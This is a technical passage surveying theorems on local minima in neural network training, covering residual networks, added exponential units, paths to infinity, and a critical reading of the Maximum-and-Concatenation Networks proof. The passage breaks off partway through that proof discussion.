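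Penalising large weights, an obvious remedy that practitioners often use, can create new local minima. Shamir's example adds ¼(w² + v²) to the loss (w(1 + v) − 1)². Without the penalty, the only point of zero gradient that is not a global minimum is a saddle point. With it, a local minimum appears near w = −1, v = −1.6. The penalised loss is about 1.05 there, compared with 0.2 for the linear predictor with v = 0 and w = 0.8. The comparison guarantee therefore fails for this penalised objective, even if the linear model has the same penalty.

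Shamir did obtain a guarantee for an actual training method by moving the skip connection so that the input reaches the output directly, instead of passing through the same readout as the block. The network becomes wᵀx + vᵀz(x), and with z fixed, its loss is convex in w and v together. Training changes z at every step, so each step of stochastic gradient descent (which updates the weights using one random example at a time) is on a different convex function. Online learning results still apply, because they hold for any sequence of convex functions. If the weights stay in a bounded region, then with high probability at least one of the iterates over T steps has an expected loss within a constant times 1/√T of that of the best linear predictor in the region. The comparison is again with a linear model, whatever the depth of z.

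### Several blocks in a chain

Standard ResNets stack many blocks, and each skip connection passes over only one of them. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019), in *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?*, asked whether local minima of these networks are still no worse than the best linear predictor.

They began with a case for skip connections, built on six examples with inputs 0 to 5 and targets

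−ρ, 1 − ρ, 2 + ρ, 3 − ρ, 4 + ρ, 5 + ρ,

for a constant ρ. The best straight line has a mean squared error of 8ρ²/15. A plain network with one ReLU unit and trained constants computes a function that is flat on one side of a kink and straight on the other. For ρ up to about 1.12, no such function beats the straight line, so none of the network's local minima do either. A ResNet that adds one ReLU unit to a skip connection does better. At ρ = 1 the construction in the paper has an error of about 0.518, against 0.533 for the line.

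The example is weaker evidence for skip connections than it first appears, because the plain network fails from lack of capacity. The lower bound holds at all of its weights, not only at local minima. A plain network with two ReLU units could compute the same function as the ResNet on these inputs, since max(x, 0) equals x when x is not negative. Kawaguchi and Bengio give a better example of a bad local minimum, in which all hidden units of a plain ReLU network are off on every example. The network's loss is then the same as if it always predicted zero, which can be far higher than the loss of a linear model.

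The obvious way to extend the proof to L blocks is to apply Shamir's single-block theorem to the last block. If h_l is the output of block l, the theorem shows that a local minimum is at least as good as the best linear predictor from h_{L−1}, the input to the last block. The proof would then need to show that h_{L−1} is at least as good as h_{L−2} for linear prediction, and so on back to the input x.

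Yun and colleagues show that this chain of comparisons can break. Their data have inputs 1, 2.5 and 3 and targets 1, 3 and 2. A network with two blocks of one ReLU unit each can map the inputs to 1, 3 and 4 after the first block and to 1, 3 and 2 after the second. This fits the data perfectly, so it is a global minimum. Yet the first block's output is worse for linear prediction than the raw inputs, since the best linear fit has a mean squared error of 0.381 from that output and 0.321 from the inputs.

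Their main theorem therefore compares the last layer with the input directly. Block l computes

h_l = h_{l−1} + V_l φ_l(U_l h_{l−1}),

where φ_l is an arbitrary network, and the single output is wᵀh_L. (The first block has no matrix U.) The theorem concerns points of zero gradient at which the loss is twice differentiable. It concludes that such a point either has a loss no higher than the best linear predictor's or has a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so it is not a local minimum. It requires that the rows of U₂, …, U_L, taken together, do not span the whole space of hidden vectors.

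This requirement leaves an unused direction in the hidden vector, which the proof relies on. Let 𝒰 be the span of those rows. If w does not lie in 𝒰, setting the gradients in the matrices V_l to zero forces Σᵢ rᵢφ_l = 0 for every block, where φ_l is that block's features on example i. Removing the blocks one at a time from Σᵢ rᵢh_L(xᵢ) = 0 then gives Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ = 0, and the result follows from convexity as before. If w does lie in 𝒰, the proof picks a direction α perpendicular to 𝒰. Changing V_l so that block l also adds some of its features along α does not change the output, because the later blocks and the readout do not depend on that direction. A much smaller change of w towards α then brings those features into the output, and the loss falls unless Σᵢ rᵢφ_l is zero.

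Yun and colleagues also assume that a certain matrix built from h_L and the curvature of the loss has full rank, but this assumption is unnecessary. As in Shamir's case w = 0, if the change in w is small enough relative to the change in V_l, the useful term dominates whatever the rank.

The remaining condition, that the rows of all the U_l together do not span the input space, is harder to meet in deeper networks. Each U_l has as many rows as φ_l has inputs, so the condition holds automatically if the total number of rows is smaller than the input dimension. With one-unit blocks, this means having fewer blocks than input coordinates. In a deeper network the rows may span the whole space, and then the theorem does not apply. Yun and colleagues conjecture that points of zero gradient are still good in that case. When the theorem applies, its bound is the linear loss regardless of depth.

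Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *ResNEsts and DenseNEsts*, avoid the unused-direction condition by making the network wider. They observe that earlier theorems left out two parts of a standard ResNet: the first layer, which expands the input to a larger dimension, and the nonlinearity just before the readout. Their model restores the expansion but not the final nonlinearity. It allows any number of blocks and outputs, but the loss must be convex and differentiable, and the hidden vector must have at least as many entries as the output.

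The key assumption is that the input and the features of all blocks except the last can be recovered from the hidden vector entering the last block, which is a sum of linear images of them. At local minima where this holds, the training loss equals that of the best linear predictor from the input and all the blocks' features. This extends Kawaguchi and Bengio's formula to a chain of blocks. The two-block example went wrong because it violated the assumption. Its hidden vector had a single coordinate, so the first block's features could not be separated from the input.

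Adding a block therefore never hurts, provided that the deeper network keeps the features of the shallower one. Training a deeper network from scratch will generally produce different features, so the result cannot be used to compare two separately trained networks. The required width also grows with depth, because the hidden vector needs at least as many entries as the input and the features of all blocks but the last combined. With 100 inputs and 50 blocks of 10 features each, it needs 100 + 49 · 10 = 590 entries. To guarantee zero square loss for arbitrary targets, there must be at least n inputs and features in total, where n is the number of training examples. The hidden vector then needs at least n − m entries, where m is the number of features in the last block. This is close to the condition for a very wide layer, so adding blocks does not avoid that condition unless the last block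 is itself very large.

The difficulty comes from adding features into one vector. A DenseNet instead appends each block's features to the hidden vector, which keeps them separate but makes the vector grow with every block. Chen and colleagues show that every local minimum of a simplified DenseNet is at least as good as the best linear predictor, assuming only that the loss is convex and differentiable. The proof is short because the readout acts on all the features directly, so the loss is convex in the readout weights.

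### Blocks close to the identity

Yun and colleagues also proved a bound with no condition on the matrices U_l. Suppose block l changes its output by at most ρ_l times any change in its input, apart from what the skip connection contributes, and outputs zero correction on a zero input. Suppose also that the slope of the loss in the output never exceeds a constant μ. Then at any point of zero gradient,

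L(θ) ≤ L_lin(a) + μ‖a‖ · (∏_l (1 + ρ_l) − 1) · (average of ‖xᵢ‖),

where a is the best linear predictor. The reason is that convexity bounds the excess loss by the average of rᵢaᵀ(h_L(xᵢ) − xᵢ), and the product measures how far a chain of such blocks can move its input.

The effect of depth depends on how ρ_l scales. If every ρ_l equals 0.01, the product for 1,000 blocks is about 21,000 and the bound is too loose to be of much use. If ρ_l is at most c/L, where L is the number of blocks, the product never exceeds eᶜ, which gives a bound that does not depend on depth. For c = 0.1, the factor in brackets is at most about 0.105. If ρ_l shrinks faster than 1/L, the extra term vanishes as the network gets deeper, and the bound approaches the linear loss but never falls below it.

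The theorem applies to the point where training ends, so blocks that start close to the identity must still be close to it then. The condition on the slope also excludes the square loss and every other loss that is strongly convex over all outputs, because their slopes grow without limit. No loss can therefore satisfy both this condition and the assumption in the near-zero claim for Maximum-and-Concatenation Networks.

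### The loss as a projection

The results so far concern whether depth does harm. In *Effect of Depth and Width on Local Minima in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2018) tried to show that it helps. Their theorem applies to fully connected networks without skip connections, trained with the square loss and using ReLU, leaky ReLU or absolute-value activations. It covers only differentiable local minima, where small changes to the weights do not cause a kink in the output for any training example by switching a unit on or off.

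For fixed on/off patterns, the outputs of such a network are linear in the weights of any single layer. Collect all outputs on all examples in a vector ŷ and all targets in a vector y. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of ŷ, with one column for each weight in the network. Then two things hold at a point of zero gradient:

- ŷ is a linear combination of the columns of D, because it is linear in the weights of each layer.
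- The error ŷ − y is perpendicular to every column of D, because the gradient of the loss is Dᵀ(ŷ − y).

Together they make ŷ the projection of y onto the span of the columns, which is the closest point to y that any linear combination of them can reach. With the loss defined as half the sum of squared errors,

L(θ) = ½‖y‖² − ½‖Py‖²,

where P is that projection. Kawaguchi and colleagues then split the last term into one contribution per unit, starting from the first layer and counting for each unit only the directions that earlier units have not already supplied. No contribution is negative. A wider or deeper network has more units, hence more terms to subtract, and on this basis the paper concludes that the quality of local minima "tends to improve" with depth and width.

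In the theorems on very wide layers, a single layer had to supply n independent directions for n examples. In this formula, the weights of all layers contribute columns to D, so many narrow layers could in principle supply enough directions together. If the columns span the whole space, the loss is zero.

But the formula does not give the number of independent directions D has at a given local minimum, and a new column can lower the loss only if it is linearly independent of the others. For example, in the deep linear network with one unit per layer, trained on the three examples with targets 1, 0 and 1, every derivative column is a multiple of the input vector (−1, 0, 1), however many layers there are. The target vector (1, 0, 1) is perpendicular to the input vector, so its projection onto these columns is zero and the average squared error stays at 2/3.

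In a ReLU network the columns can all be zero. If the last hidden layer is off on every example, the output and D are both zero, and the formula gives L = ½‖y‖², the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Such a point is a local minimum at any depth and any width that allows the weights to switch the layer off. The formula also holds at saddle points, because its derivation uses only the zero gradient, so it cannot by itself distinguish good stopping points from bad ones. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no advance guarantee on the loss unless the widths are very large, and they use experiments, covered in a later section, to see how it behaves in trained networks.

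They do derive such a guarantee for random data. The network has one hidden layer of d units, and there are m examples with k inputs each, with inputs and targets drawn independently from a normal distribution. If m is much larger than kd, the loss at a differentiable local minimum is about (1 − kd/m) · ½‖y‖². If kd is sufficiently larger than m, the loss there is zero with high probability. The proof fixes which units are on for which examples before drawing the data, and it needs these patterns to be sufficiently varied. In a real network, the patterns depend on the data and on training. The result also covers only width, since the network has one hidden layer.

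Another theorem in the paper extends the comparison with simpler models to plain networks, which have no skip connections. It applies to a local minimum where each hidden layer has at least as many units that act linearly on the training data as the network has outputs, and where these units have zero weights to the remaining units of the next hidden layer. A ReLU, for example, acts linearly when it is on for every training example. At such a minimum, the linear units behave like a skip connection, and the loss is no higher than that of linear regression on the inputs and all the hidden layers' outputs. As with the residual blocks, deeper layers can lower this bound only by contributing new features.

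The restriction to differentiable points is a limitation because minima can concentrate at kinks, where the network is not differentiable, even though kinks occupy zero volume in the space of weights. For example, the only minimum of |θ| is at its only kink. Kawaguchi and Bengio's theorem avoids this problem because it uses derivatives only with respect to W and V, and the network is always differentiable in those weights.

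Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2019), in *Every Local Minimum Value Is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model*, extended the projection idea to any convex differentiable loss and any network whose output is a linear combination of its own parameter derivatives, which holds whenever the last layer is linear and trained. At a differentiable point of zero gradient, the network's training loss is no higher than that of any linear combination of its derivative columns. At a local minimum, this also holds for combinations that include the derivative columns at nearby points with the same outputs. These extra columns rule out the saddle point at the origin of (w₁w₂ − 1)² as a local minimum, because the move to (0, t) from the discussion of linear networks supplies a nonzero column. For Shamir's ResNet, the same principle gives a loss bound no higher than the loss of the best linear predictor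 from x and z(x).

The extra columns do not help in the ReLU network whose last hidden layer is off. That layer stays off under any small enough change to the weights, so the derivatives at nearby weights are also zero. The principle therefore allows a loss as high as the zero predictor's at every depth.

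## Adding an exponential unit to remove bad local minima

An exponential unit computes exp(wᵀx + b), which is positive for every input x and all w and b, whereas a ReLU can output zero. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima* that adding such a unit to the output of a binary classifier and penalising the weight that connects it leaves no bad local minima. Xie and colleagues use this idea in MCN, which has exponential units in its layers but no such penalty.

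### The proof

Let f(x) be the output of the original network, with weights θ. The enlarged network outputs f(x) + a·exp(wᵀx + b), where a, w and b are new trainable weights, and the new objective is

L̃(θ, a, w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ) + a·exp(wᵀxᵢ + b), yᵢ) + λa²

for some fixed λ > 0. Suppose that ℓ is convex and differentiable in the output and that the training inputs are all distinct. At a local minimum of L̃, write cᵢ for exp(wᵀxᵢ + b) and rᵢ for the slope of the loss at the network's output on example i.

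The slope of L̃ in a is (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢcᵢ + 2λa. Because the exponential function is its own derivative, the slope in b is a · (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢcᵢ. At a local minimum both slopes are zero, so multiplying the first by a and subtracting the second gives 2λa² = 0, and therefore a = 0. The added unit then contributes nothing, and the enlarged network computes the same function as the original.

When a = 0, changing w does not change the output. Every point (θ, 0, w′, b) with w′ close to w then has the same loss and is also a local minimum, as in the proof for linear networks. The slope in a must be zero at all these points, since otherwise a small move of a, up or down, would lower the loss. (The penalty cannot prevent this, because it grows only with a².) Hence

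Σᵢ rᵢ exp(w′ᵀxᵢ + b) = 0 for every w′ near w.

Now set w′ = w + δu for any direction u and expand in powers of the small number δ. Each power must vanish separately, so

Σᵢ rᵢcᵢ (uᵀxᵢ)ᵏ = 0 for k = 0, 1, 2, … and every u.

These sums are zero for every u, so they remain zero if we replace (uᵀxᵢ)ᵏ with any product of input coordinates. Therefore Σᵢ rᵢcᵢP(xᵢ) = 0 for every polynomial P.

The last step uses the fact that the training set is finite. For distinct points x₁, …, xₙ on a line and any values v₁, …, vₙ, Lagrange's formula

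P(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ ∏_{j≠i} (x − xⱼ)/(xᵢ − xⱼ)

gives a polynomial with P(xᵢ) = vᵢ. For inputs with several coordinates, one can apply the formula to their projections onto a direction in which they all differ. Choosing vᵢ = rᵢ/cᵢ turns the sum into Σᵢ rᵢ² = 0. The slope is therefore zero on every example, and by convexity each output is the best possible one for its example.

The polynomial appears only in the proof, so it does not matter that its degree may be n − 1 and its coefficients huge. One unit is enough, rather than a layer of n, because small changes to w around a local minimum produce all the features exp(w′ᵀx + b) with w′ close to w, and n of these can give a feature matrix of rank n.

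The decrease in loss that the proof guarantees can be extremely small. Suppose f outputs zero on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 1, −2 and 1, the loss is the square loss, and a, w and b are all zero. The slopes rᵢ are −2, 4 and −2. Both Σᵢ rᵢ and Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ are zero, so the first term that can lower the loss is quadratic in w. Moving w and a together changes the loss by about −(2/3)aw² + (1 + λ)a², whose minimum over a is −w⁴/(9(1 + λ)). With λ = 1 and w = 0.1, the loss falls from 2 by at most about 0.000006.

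For their classification setting, Liang and colleagues quantify this using the degree p of a polynomial that classifies every example correctly. A point of zero gradient must be a global minimum if the loss nearby is lower by at most a constant times the (2p + 1)th power of the distance from the point. When a linear function separates the classes, p is 1 and second derivatives are enough to find a direction that lowers the loss. Otherwise the saddle points can be flatter, like those that Furman and colleagues found in tree tensor networks. Furman and colleagues also cite a result that finding even a fourth-order local minimum can be NP-hard when such flat saddle points are present, meaning that no efficient method is known.

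### Conditions on the task, the loss and the data

The 2018 theorem concerns binary classification with labels ±1 and assumes that the original network can classify every training example correctly. The loss must be a non-decreasing, twice differentiable function of −y·f(x). Its slope can be zero only at global minima where −y·f(x) is negative, meaning the example is classified correctly. The standard choice is max(1 − y·f(x), 0)ᵖ with p ≥ 3, a smooth version of the hinge loss. The polynomial P then only needs to have the same sign as yᵢ at each xᵢ. This gives all terms of Σᵢ rᵢcᵢP(xᵢ) = 0 the same sign, so each of them is zero.

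If the loss is also convex, the theorem holds even when the network cannot classify every example correctly, for instance because two people gave the same image different labels. The network f can have any architecture and activations, because the proof never changes θ.

Liang and colleagues also prove two variants. In the first, a power (wᵀx + b)ᵖ can replace the exponential if a polynomial of degree at most p classifies the data correctly. The second applies to fully connected networks with differentiable activations. It replaces the single unit connecting input directly to output with an exponential unit in every layer, and penalizes the weights leaving those units.

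The type of unit added matters. In the earlier paper *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) added a small one-layer network in parallel with a deep one. With ReLUs in the added network, they constructed local minima where the share of data misclassified is at least the share in the rarer class, even with more units than examples. With a smooth hinge loss and linearly separable data, adding one softplus unit is enough to make every local minimum classify the training set perfectly.

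In *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2019) extended the result to networks with several outputs and to any differentiable convex loss, including the square loss and cross-entropy. They add one exponential unit per output and penalise all the connecting weights. At every local minimum of the enlarged objective, the added units contribute nothing and θ is a global minimum of the original training loss. If no input occurs with two different targets, the loss need not be convex, as long as its gradient with respect to the output is zero only at global minima.

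This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the enlarged objective often has no local minima. The proof shows that at a local minimum every output is the best possible for its example, or the best compromise among the targets if an input occurs several times. Local minima therefore exist only if the original network can produce all these outputs at once. If it can, any θ that does so, together with a = 0, is a global minimum of L̃. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling point out that this condition is weaker than the one in the theorems on very wide layers, because the network has to fit only the given targets and not arbitrary ones.

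For a linear network trained on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, all local minima are global and have loss 2/3. Adding the exponential unit leaves the network with no local minima, so the theorem is vacuously true in this case.

The logistic loss fails in the same way on every data set with consistent labels, since its slope is never zero at a finite output. Sun and colleagues state the theorem for this loss and add that L̃ has at least one local minimum, which the proof above rules out. Liang and colleagues showed in their earlier paper that, when the data contain both classes, a feedforward network with the logistic loss misclassifies some example at every point of zero gradient. This is because if a network classifies everything correctly, scaling up its last layer lowers the loss on every example.

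### Minima at infinity

The proof holds θ fixed, so it shows that when θ is not a global minimum, L̃ has no local minimum in a, w and b at that θ. A descent method that is stuck in θ can still lower L̃ by changing these new weights, and Kawaguchi and Kaelbling show that the weights may then grow without bound.

Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi reduced the device to its core by removing the unit and the network. For any loss L(θ) whose lowest value is zero, they define

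L̃(θ, a, b) = L(θ) · (1 + (a·eᵇ − 1)²) + λa².

If the slopes in a and b are both zero, the same subtraction as before gives a = 0. The slope in a is then −2L(θ)eᵇ, which is zero only if L(θ) = 0. So the modified loss has no bad local minima, even though the argument uses nothing about L except that its minimum is zero. The paper leaves readers to judge whether this is "trivial, deep, or both".

To see what happens during training, take the one-parameter loss L(θ) = (max(θ, 0) − 1)², which is the small ReLU network from the opening section with its readout weight fixed at 1. Its global minimum is at θ = 1, and θ = −1 is a bad local minimum with loss 1. At θ = −1 the modified loss is

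1 + (a·eᵇ − 1)² + λa².

For a given b, the best choice of a makes the modified loss 1 + λ/(e²ᵇ + λ). With λ = 1, this is 1.5 at b = 0, about 1.12 at b = 1 and about 1.0025 at b = 3. It keeps falling as b grows but never reaches 1. θ stays at −1 because the slope of L is zero there. The bad local minimum has moved to b = ∞, so it no longer counts as a local minimum, but the original loss is still 1.

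The modification also does not change the path that θ takes from any starting point under gradient descent with very small steps. The gradient of L̃ in θ is the gradient of L multiplied by 1 + (a·eᵇ − 1)², which is always at least 1, so θ moves in the same direction at least as fast. If the original training would have ended in a bad local minimum, the modified training will too.

An exponential unit inside a network can do better, because it changes the outputs and therefore the slopes rᵢ that drive updates to the other weights. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling give conditions under which this creates a direction of descent in θ. But the unit cannot help if small changes to θ do not change the output of f. For example, suppose a ReLU network is wide enough to compute |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) and is trained on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, but all its hidden units are off on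 these examples. Adding an exponential unit with w = 0 and a·eᵇ = 2/3 makes the enlarged network output 2/3 on all three.

Without the penalty, this point is a local minimum with loss 2/9, since changing a·eᵇ by s and w by t raises the loss by s² + 4t²/27 to second order. The penalty is therefore essential to the theorem. With the penalty, the point is not a local minimum, because lowering a and raising b while keeping a·eᵇ at 2/3 reduces the objective. But the objective along this path is 2/9 + λa², which falls only towards 2/9. If w starts at exactly zero, the symmetry of the data keeps it there, and the loss never gets below 2/9, although the original network could reach zero.

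How far the loss falls along such a path depends on the data. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling work out a case with one example, where the original network outputs 2 and the target is 1. Along a path with a → 0 and b → ∞, the enlarged network's loss L̃ tends to zero, while θ and its original loss of 1 do not change. In a second case, there are two examples with targets 1 and −1, and the original network outputs zero on both. The path they give lowers the sum of squared errors only from 2 to 1, because the added unit fits one target and outputs nearly zero on the other example.

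They suggest monitoring the size of the added weights and switching to a global search method if the weights keep growing. This may be hard in practice because the growth can be slow. In the one-parameter example, gradient descent with very small steps makes b grow like ½·ln(4λt), where t is the training time (the number of steps times the step size). With λ = 1, b reaches 5 only at about t = 5,500, when the modified loss is already within 0.0001 of its limit.

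Paths to infinity also occur without the exponential unit. The three-weight linear network from the opening section has one, and *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) finds them in ordinary fully connected layers. Whether divergence is a failure depends on how low the loss gets along the path. *SAD Neural Networks* (2025) proves that for certain networks and targets, once gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) brings the loss below some positive level, the loss tends to zero while the weights grow without bound.

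### Ruling out paths to infinity

In their 2019 paper, Liang and colleagues aimed to rule out both bad local minima and decreasing paths to infinity. Their objective is coercive, meaning it tends to infinity whenever the weights do, so a descent method cannot escape to infinity. Penalising every weight achieves this, but the difficulty is choosing a penalty that doesn't create new bad local minima, as happened in Shamir's example with a residual block.

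The basic result is for binary classification with one hidden layer of m units, each computing aⱼ · max(wⱼᵀx + bⱼ, 0)², the squared version of a ReLU. The penalty is

(1/3) Σⱼ λⱼ (|aⱼ|³ + 2(‖wⱼ‖² + bⱼ²)^{3/2}),

with a separate constant λⱼ for each unit. The training inputs must be distinct and the loss may be, for example, the logistic loss. If m is at least n + 1, there is a threshold λ₀, which depends on the data and the loss, such that for almost all choices of the λⱼ between 0 and λ₀, every local minimum classifies all training examples correctly.

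The proof again relies on finding a unit that contributes nothing. At a point of zero gradient, each unit satisfies |aⱼ| = ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖, so either all its weights are zero or the unit is active, with both aⱼ and (wⱼ, bⱼ) nonzero. If the unit is active, the gradient equations force λⱼ to be an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the n slopes of the loss, the sign of aⱼ and the unit's on/off pattern. If all m units were active, the m constants λⱼ would have to come from only n free numbers and a finite set of signs and patterns. When m > n, this is possible only for a set of constants with zero volume, so for almost all choices at least one unit has all its weights equal to zero.

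Switching on that inactive unit with weights of size δ changes the objective by about δ³(λⱼ + S), where S is a weighted sum of the slopes and can have either sign. At a local minimum this change cannot be negative, so |S| ≤ λⱼ. Combining these bounds with a network that classifies every example correctly shows that every slope is small. The logistic loss in natural logarithms has a slope of size ½ at an output of zero, so an example with a slope smaller in size is classified correctly.

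Here the penalty is of the same order as the effect of switching the unit on, whereas for the exponential unit it was negligible by comparison. The slopes only have to be small, while the exponential unit required them to be exactly zero. Liang and colleagues therefore prove perfect classification rather than zero loss, and they say they did not show that every local minimum of the penalised objective is global. The survey by Sun and colleagues claims this stronger conclusion when it restates the theorem.

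The width condition is close to necessary. If m is smaller than n, then for some data sets the penalised logistic loss has a local minimum that misclassifies at least a fraction 1 − m/n of the examples. A smaller width is enough only for special data. If some quadratic function of the d input coordinates separates the classes, 2d + 4 units with activation t² are enough, provided the λⱼ are all different.

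Liang and colleagues extend the theorem to deep convolutional networks with leaky ReLU in the earlier layers, squared ReLU in the last hidden layer, and an extra penalty that keeps the size of each filter near 1. The last hidden layer must have more than (d + ls)n units, where l is the number of layers and s is the filter length, so the required width grows with depth. With 1,000 examples, 100 input coordinates and filters of length 3, the layer must have more than 130,000 units for 10 layers and more than 250,000 for 50.

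## Maximum-and-Concatenation Networks: the layer and the published theorem

The exponential unit in the last section is added beside an existing network and needs a penalty on its connecting weight. Xie and colleagues presented MCNs at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their networks have exponential units inside every layer, use no penalty, and rely on added layers to reduce the loss. Their main theorem compares an MCN with the same network one layer shorter. A second theorem, on the functions that MCNs can approximate, is meant to extend this comparison to a guarantee of near-zero training loss.

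### The layer

An MCN starts from the input x₀ = x and computes a sequence of vectors x₁, x₂, …, which we can call its states. Layer k + 1 joins two vectors end to end:

xₖ₊₁ = [ L xₖ ; exp(Ã x₀) + max(W xₖ, σ(A xⱼ)) ].

Here L, Ã, W and A are weight matrices, and each layer has its own set. The exponential and the maximum act on each entry separately, σ is a fixed activation, and xⱼ is an earlier state (possibly x₀ or xₖ itself) that the designer chooses.

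The linear part, L xₖ, is this architecture's skip connection. It carries information from the previous state past the nonlinear part, and the square-loss formula at the end of this section depends on it.

The maximum supplies the nonlinearity. The larger of two linear functions has a kink where they cross, so it can separate points that no single plane can. For example, max(x, −x) = |x| exactly fits the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1. If σ(A xⱼ) is held at zero, the maximum is an ordinary ReLU. Xie and colleagues note that several known architectures, including ResNets, are special cases of the design.

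The exponential part is included for the theorem about local minima. It takes the raw input at every depth, whereas a layer of an ordinary network receives only the previous layer's output. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, unlike the coefficient a of the unit that Liang and colleagues added, which is trainable and penalised. The exponential part is therefore positive at all finite weights, so training can push it towards zero but never make it exactly zero.

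The formula has no added constants, which the published proof omits for simplicity. Without them, exp(Ã x₀) equals 1 at x₀ = 0 for every Ã, so from here on each of the four maps may include a trainable constant.

A readout Ψ maps the final state to the output. In the paper's general setup, Ψ can be fixed or trained, but the main theorem requires it to be fixed so that the longer and shorter networks share it.

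### The theorem about one extra layer

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns an MCN with l + 1 layers and makes four assumptions:

- The direct branch from the input uses the exponential function.
- The loss is convex and differentiable in the output.
- The last two states have the same number of entries.
- The readout is fixed and injective, meaning that it never maps two different states to the same output.

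The training inputs must also be distinct. The conclusion is that every local minimum θ of the network with l + 1 layers satisfies

L(θ) ≤ min L(θ′),

where the minimum runs over all weights θ′ of the network consisting of the first l layers. If the loss is also strongly convex, and the final states of the two networks differ on at least one training example, the inequality is strict.

Suppose the lowest reachable loss is 0.5 with three layers and 0.2 with four. The theorem then guarantees that every local minimum has a loss of at most 0.5 with four layers and at most 0.2 with five. It still permits a four-layer local minimum with a loss of 0.4, which is bad in the strict sense because the same network can reach 0.2. But it rules out local minima with a higher loss than the best network with one layer fewer.

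The theorem requires the linear readout to be injective, which is possible only if the final state has no more entries than the output. That excludes most classifiers, including the image networks in the paper, which turn 512 features into 10 class scores. The proof instead needs the readout to be surjective using the entries with exponentials alone, meaning that those entries are enough to produce every possible output. Both conditions can hold only if the final layer has no linear part. The argument for the inequality never uses injectivity, which matters only for the strict version, so it seems best to read the theorem as one about surjective readouts.

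### How the published proof goes

Let hᵢ be the final state of the longer network on example i, at a local minimum, and let hᵢ′ be the final state of the shorter network at any weights. Let gᵢ be the vector of slopes of the loss in the entries of hᵢ. Because the readout is linear, the loss is convex in the final state, so

L(θ′) − L(θ) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ · (hᵢ′ − hᵢ).

The two states can be subtracted because they have the same number of entries. The goal of the proof is to show that the right-hand side is zero.

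The first step varies only the matrix Ã in the last layer. Take one entry m of the nonlinear part, write cᵢ for the value of its exponential on example i, and write gᵢₘ for the slope of the loss in that entry. Adding a small multiple δu of a direction u to the corresponding row of Ã multiplies cᵢ by exp(δu·xᵢ). The entry changes by

cᵢ (δ(u·xᵢ) + δ²(u·xᵢ)²/2 + …).

Multiplying by the slopes and adding over the examples gives the change in the loss, up to a remainder of order δ². The loss cannot fall near a local minimum. Xie and colleagues treat the remainder as negligible and conclude that every power of δ has a zero coefficient:

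Σᵢ gᵢₘcᵢ (u·xᵢ)ᵗ = 0 for t = 1, 2, 3, … and every u.

For t = 1 this is the condition that the gradient is zero. For t = 2 the term is of the same order as the remainder, and the next section gives a network in which the conclusion is false. The proof with a penalised unit avoids this difficulty because the coefficient a is zero at a local minimum, so changing w has no effect on the output and there is no remainder to neglect.

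The second step extends the argument from powers to polynomials. As in the earlier proof, if the sums vanish for all u, then Σᵢ gᵢₘcᵢP(xᵢ) = 0 for every polynomial P with no constant term. The proof then requires a polynomial that takes prescribed values at the training inputs. For inputs with one coordinate, Lagrange's formula provides it.

Gasca and Sauer (2000), in *Polynomial interpolation in several variables*, give a version of Lagrange's formula for any number of coordinates. It replaces each x − xⱼ with a function Hⱼ of the form a·x + b that is zero at the input xⱼ and nonzero at all the other inputs. The resulting polynomial has degree at most n − 1. With two or more coordinates, no fixed family with only n free coefficients can fit arbitrary values at every set of n points. For example, the functions a + bx + cy can fit any values at three points in the plane unless the points lie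 on a line. Polynomials of degree 2, which have six coefficients, can fit any values at any three points.

The MCN paper's version of this fact starts at degree 1, omitting the constant term. It is false for a single example, because the degree is at most n − 1 = 0 and no terms remain. It is also false whenever one of the inputs is zero. Including a trainable constant in Ã fixes this, because the gradient with respect to that constant gives the missing equation Σᵢ gᵢₘcᵢ = 0.

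In the last step, Xie and colleagues choose a polynomial whose value at xᵢ is the m-th entry of hᵢ′ − hᵢ divided by cᵢ. The sum over examples then becomes the contribution of entry m to the convexity bound, so that contribution is zero. The entries of the linear part contain no exponential, so for these they use the equation of an entry that has one and choose a polynomial that also includes the ratio of the two slopes. This requires dividing by gᵢₘ on every example. They justify the division by setting aside the case in which these slopes are zero, since a surjective readout then already gives the lowest possible loss.

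But if the first step were correct, that case would be the only one. Choosing P(xᵢ) = gᵢₘ/cᵢ turns the equation into Σᵢ gᵢₘ² = 0, as in the proof with a penalised unit, so every slope in the nonlinear part is zero. If the readout is surjective on that part, every output is then the best possible one for its example. The argument would therefore show that all local minima have the lowest conceivable loss regardless of depth, even in an MCN with one layer. This is much stronger than the theorem, which is a reason to doubt the proof.

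The paper contains no separate argument for the strict inequality, but strong convexity supplies one. With constant μ, it adds

(μ/2n) Σᵢ ‖Ψhᵢ′ − Ψhᵢ‖²

to the right-hand side of the convexity bound. This is positive if the outputs differ on some example. The theorem only assumes that the states differ, and injectivity is what guarantees that different states give different outputs.

### From one extra layer to near-zero loss

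Corollary 4.1 is the near-zero guarantee for MCNs, and it assumes a differentiable and strongly convex loss.

Theorem 1 alone does not guarantee that local minima have near-zero loss. If the best loss with l layers were 0.1 + 1/l, it would strictly decrease with each new layer and all local minima would satisfy the theorem, but none would have a loss below 0.1. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and combine the monotone decrease with their approximation theorem, which is supposed to show that the best reachable loss tends to zero.

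The paper gives no separate proof of the corollary. The argument appears only in the appendix, in the proof of a later theorem about extending existing networks, and it has three steps:

1. Some polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through all the training data.
2. After some modification near the boundary of the input region, this polynomial satisfies the conditions of the approximation theorem, so MCNs can come as close to it as desired. The best loss with l layers therefore tends to zero.
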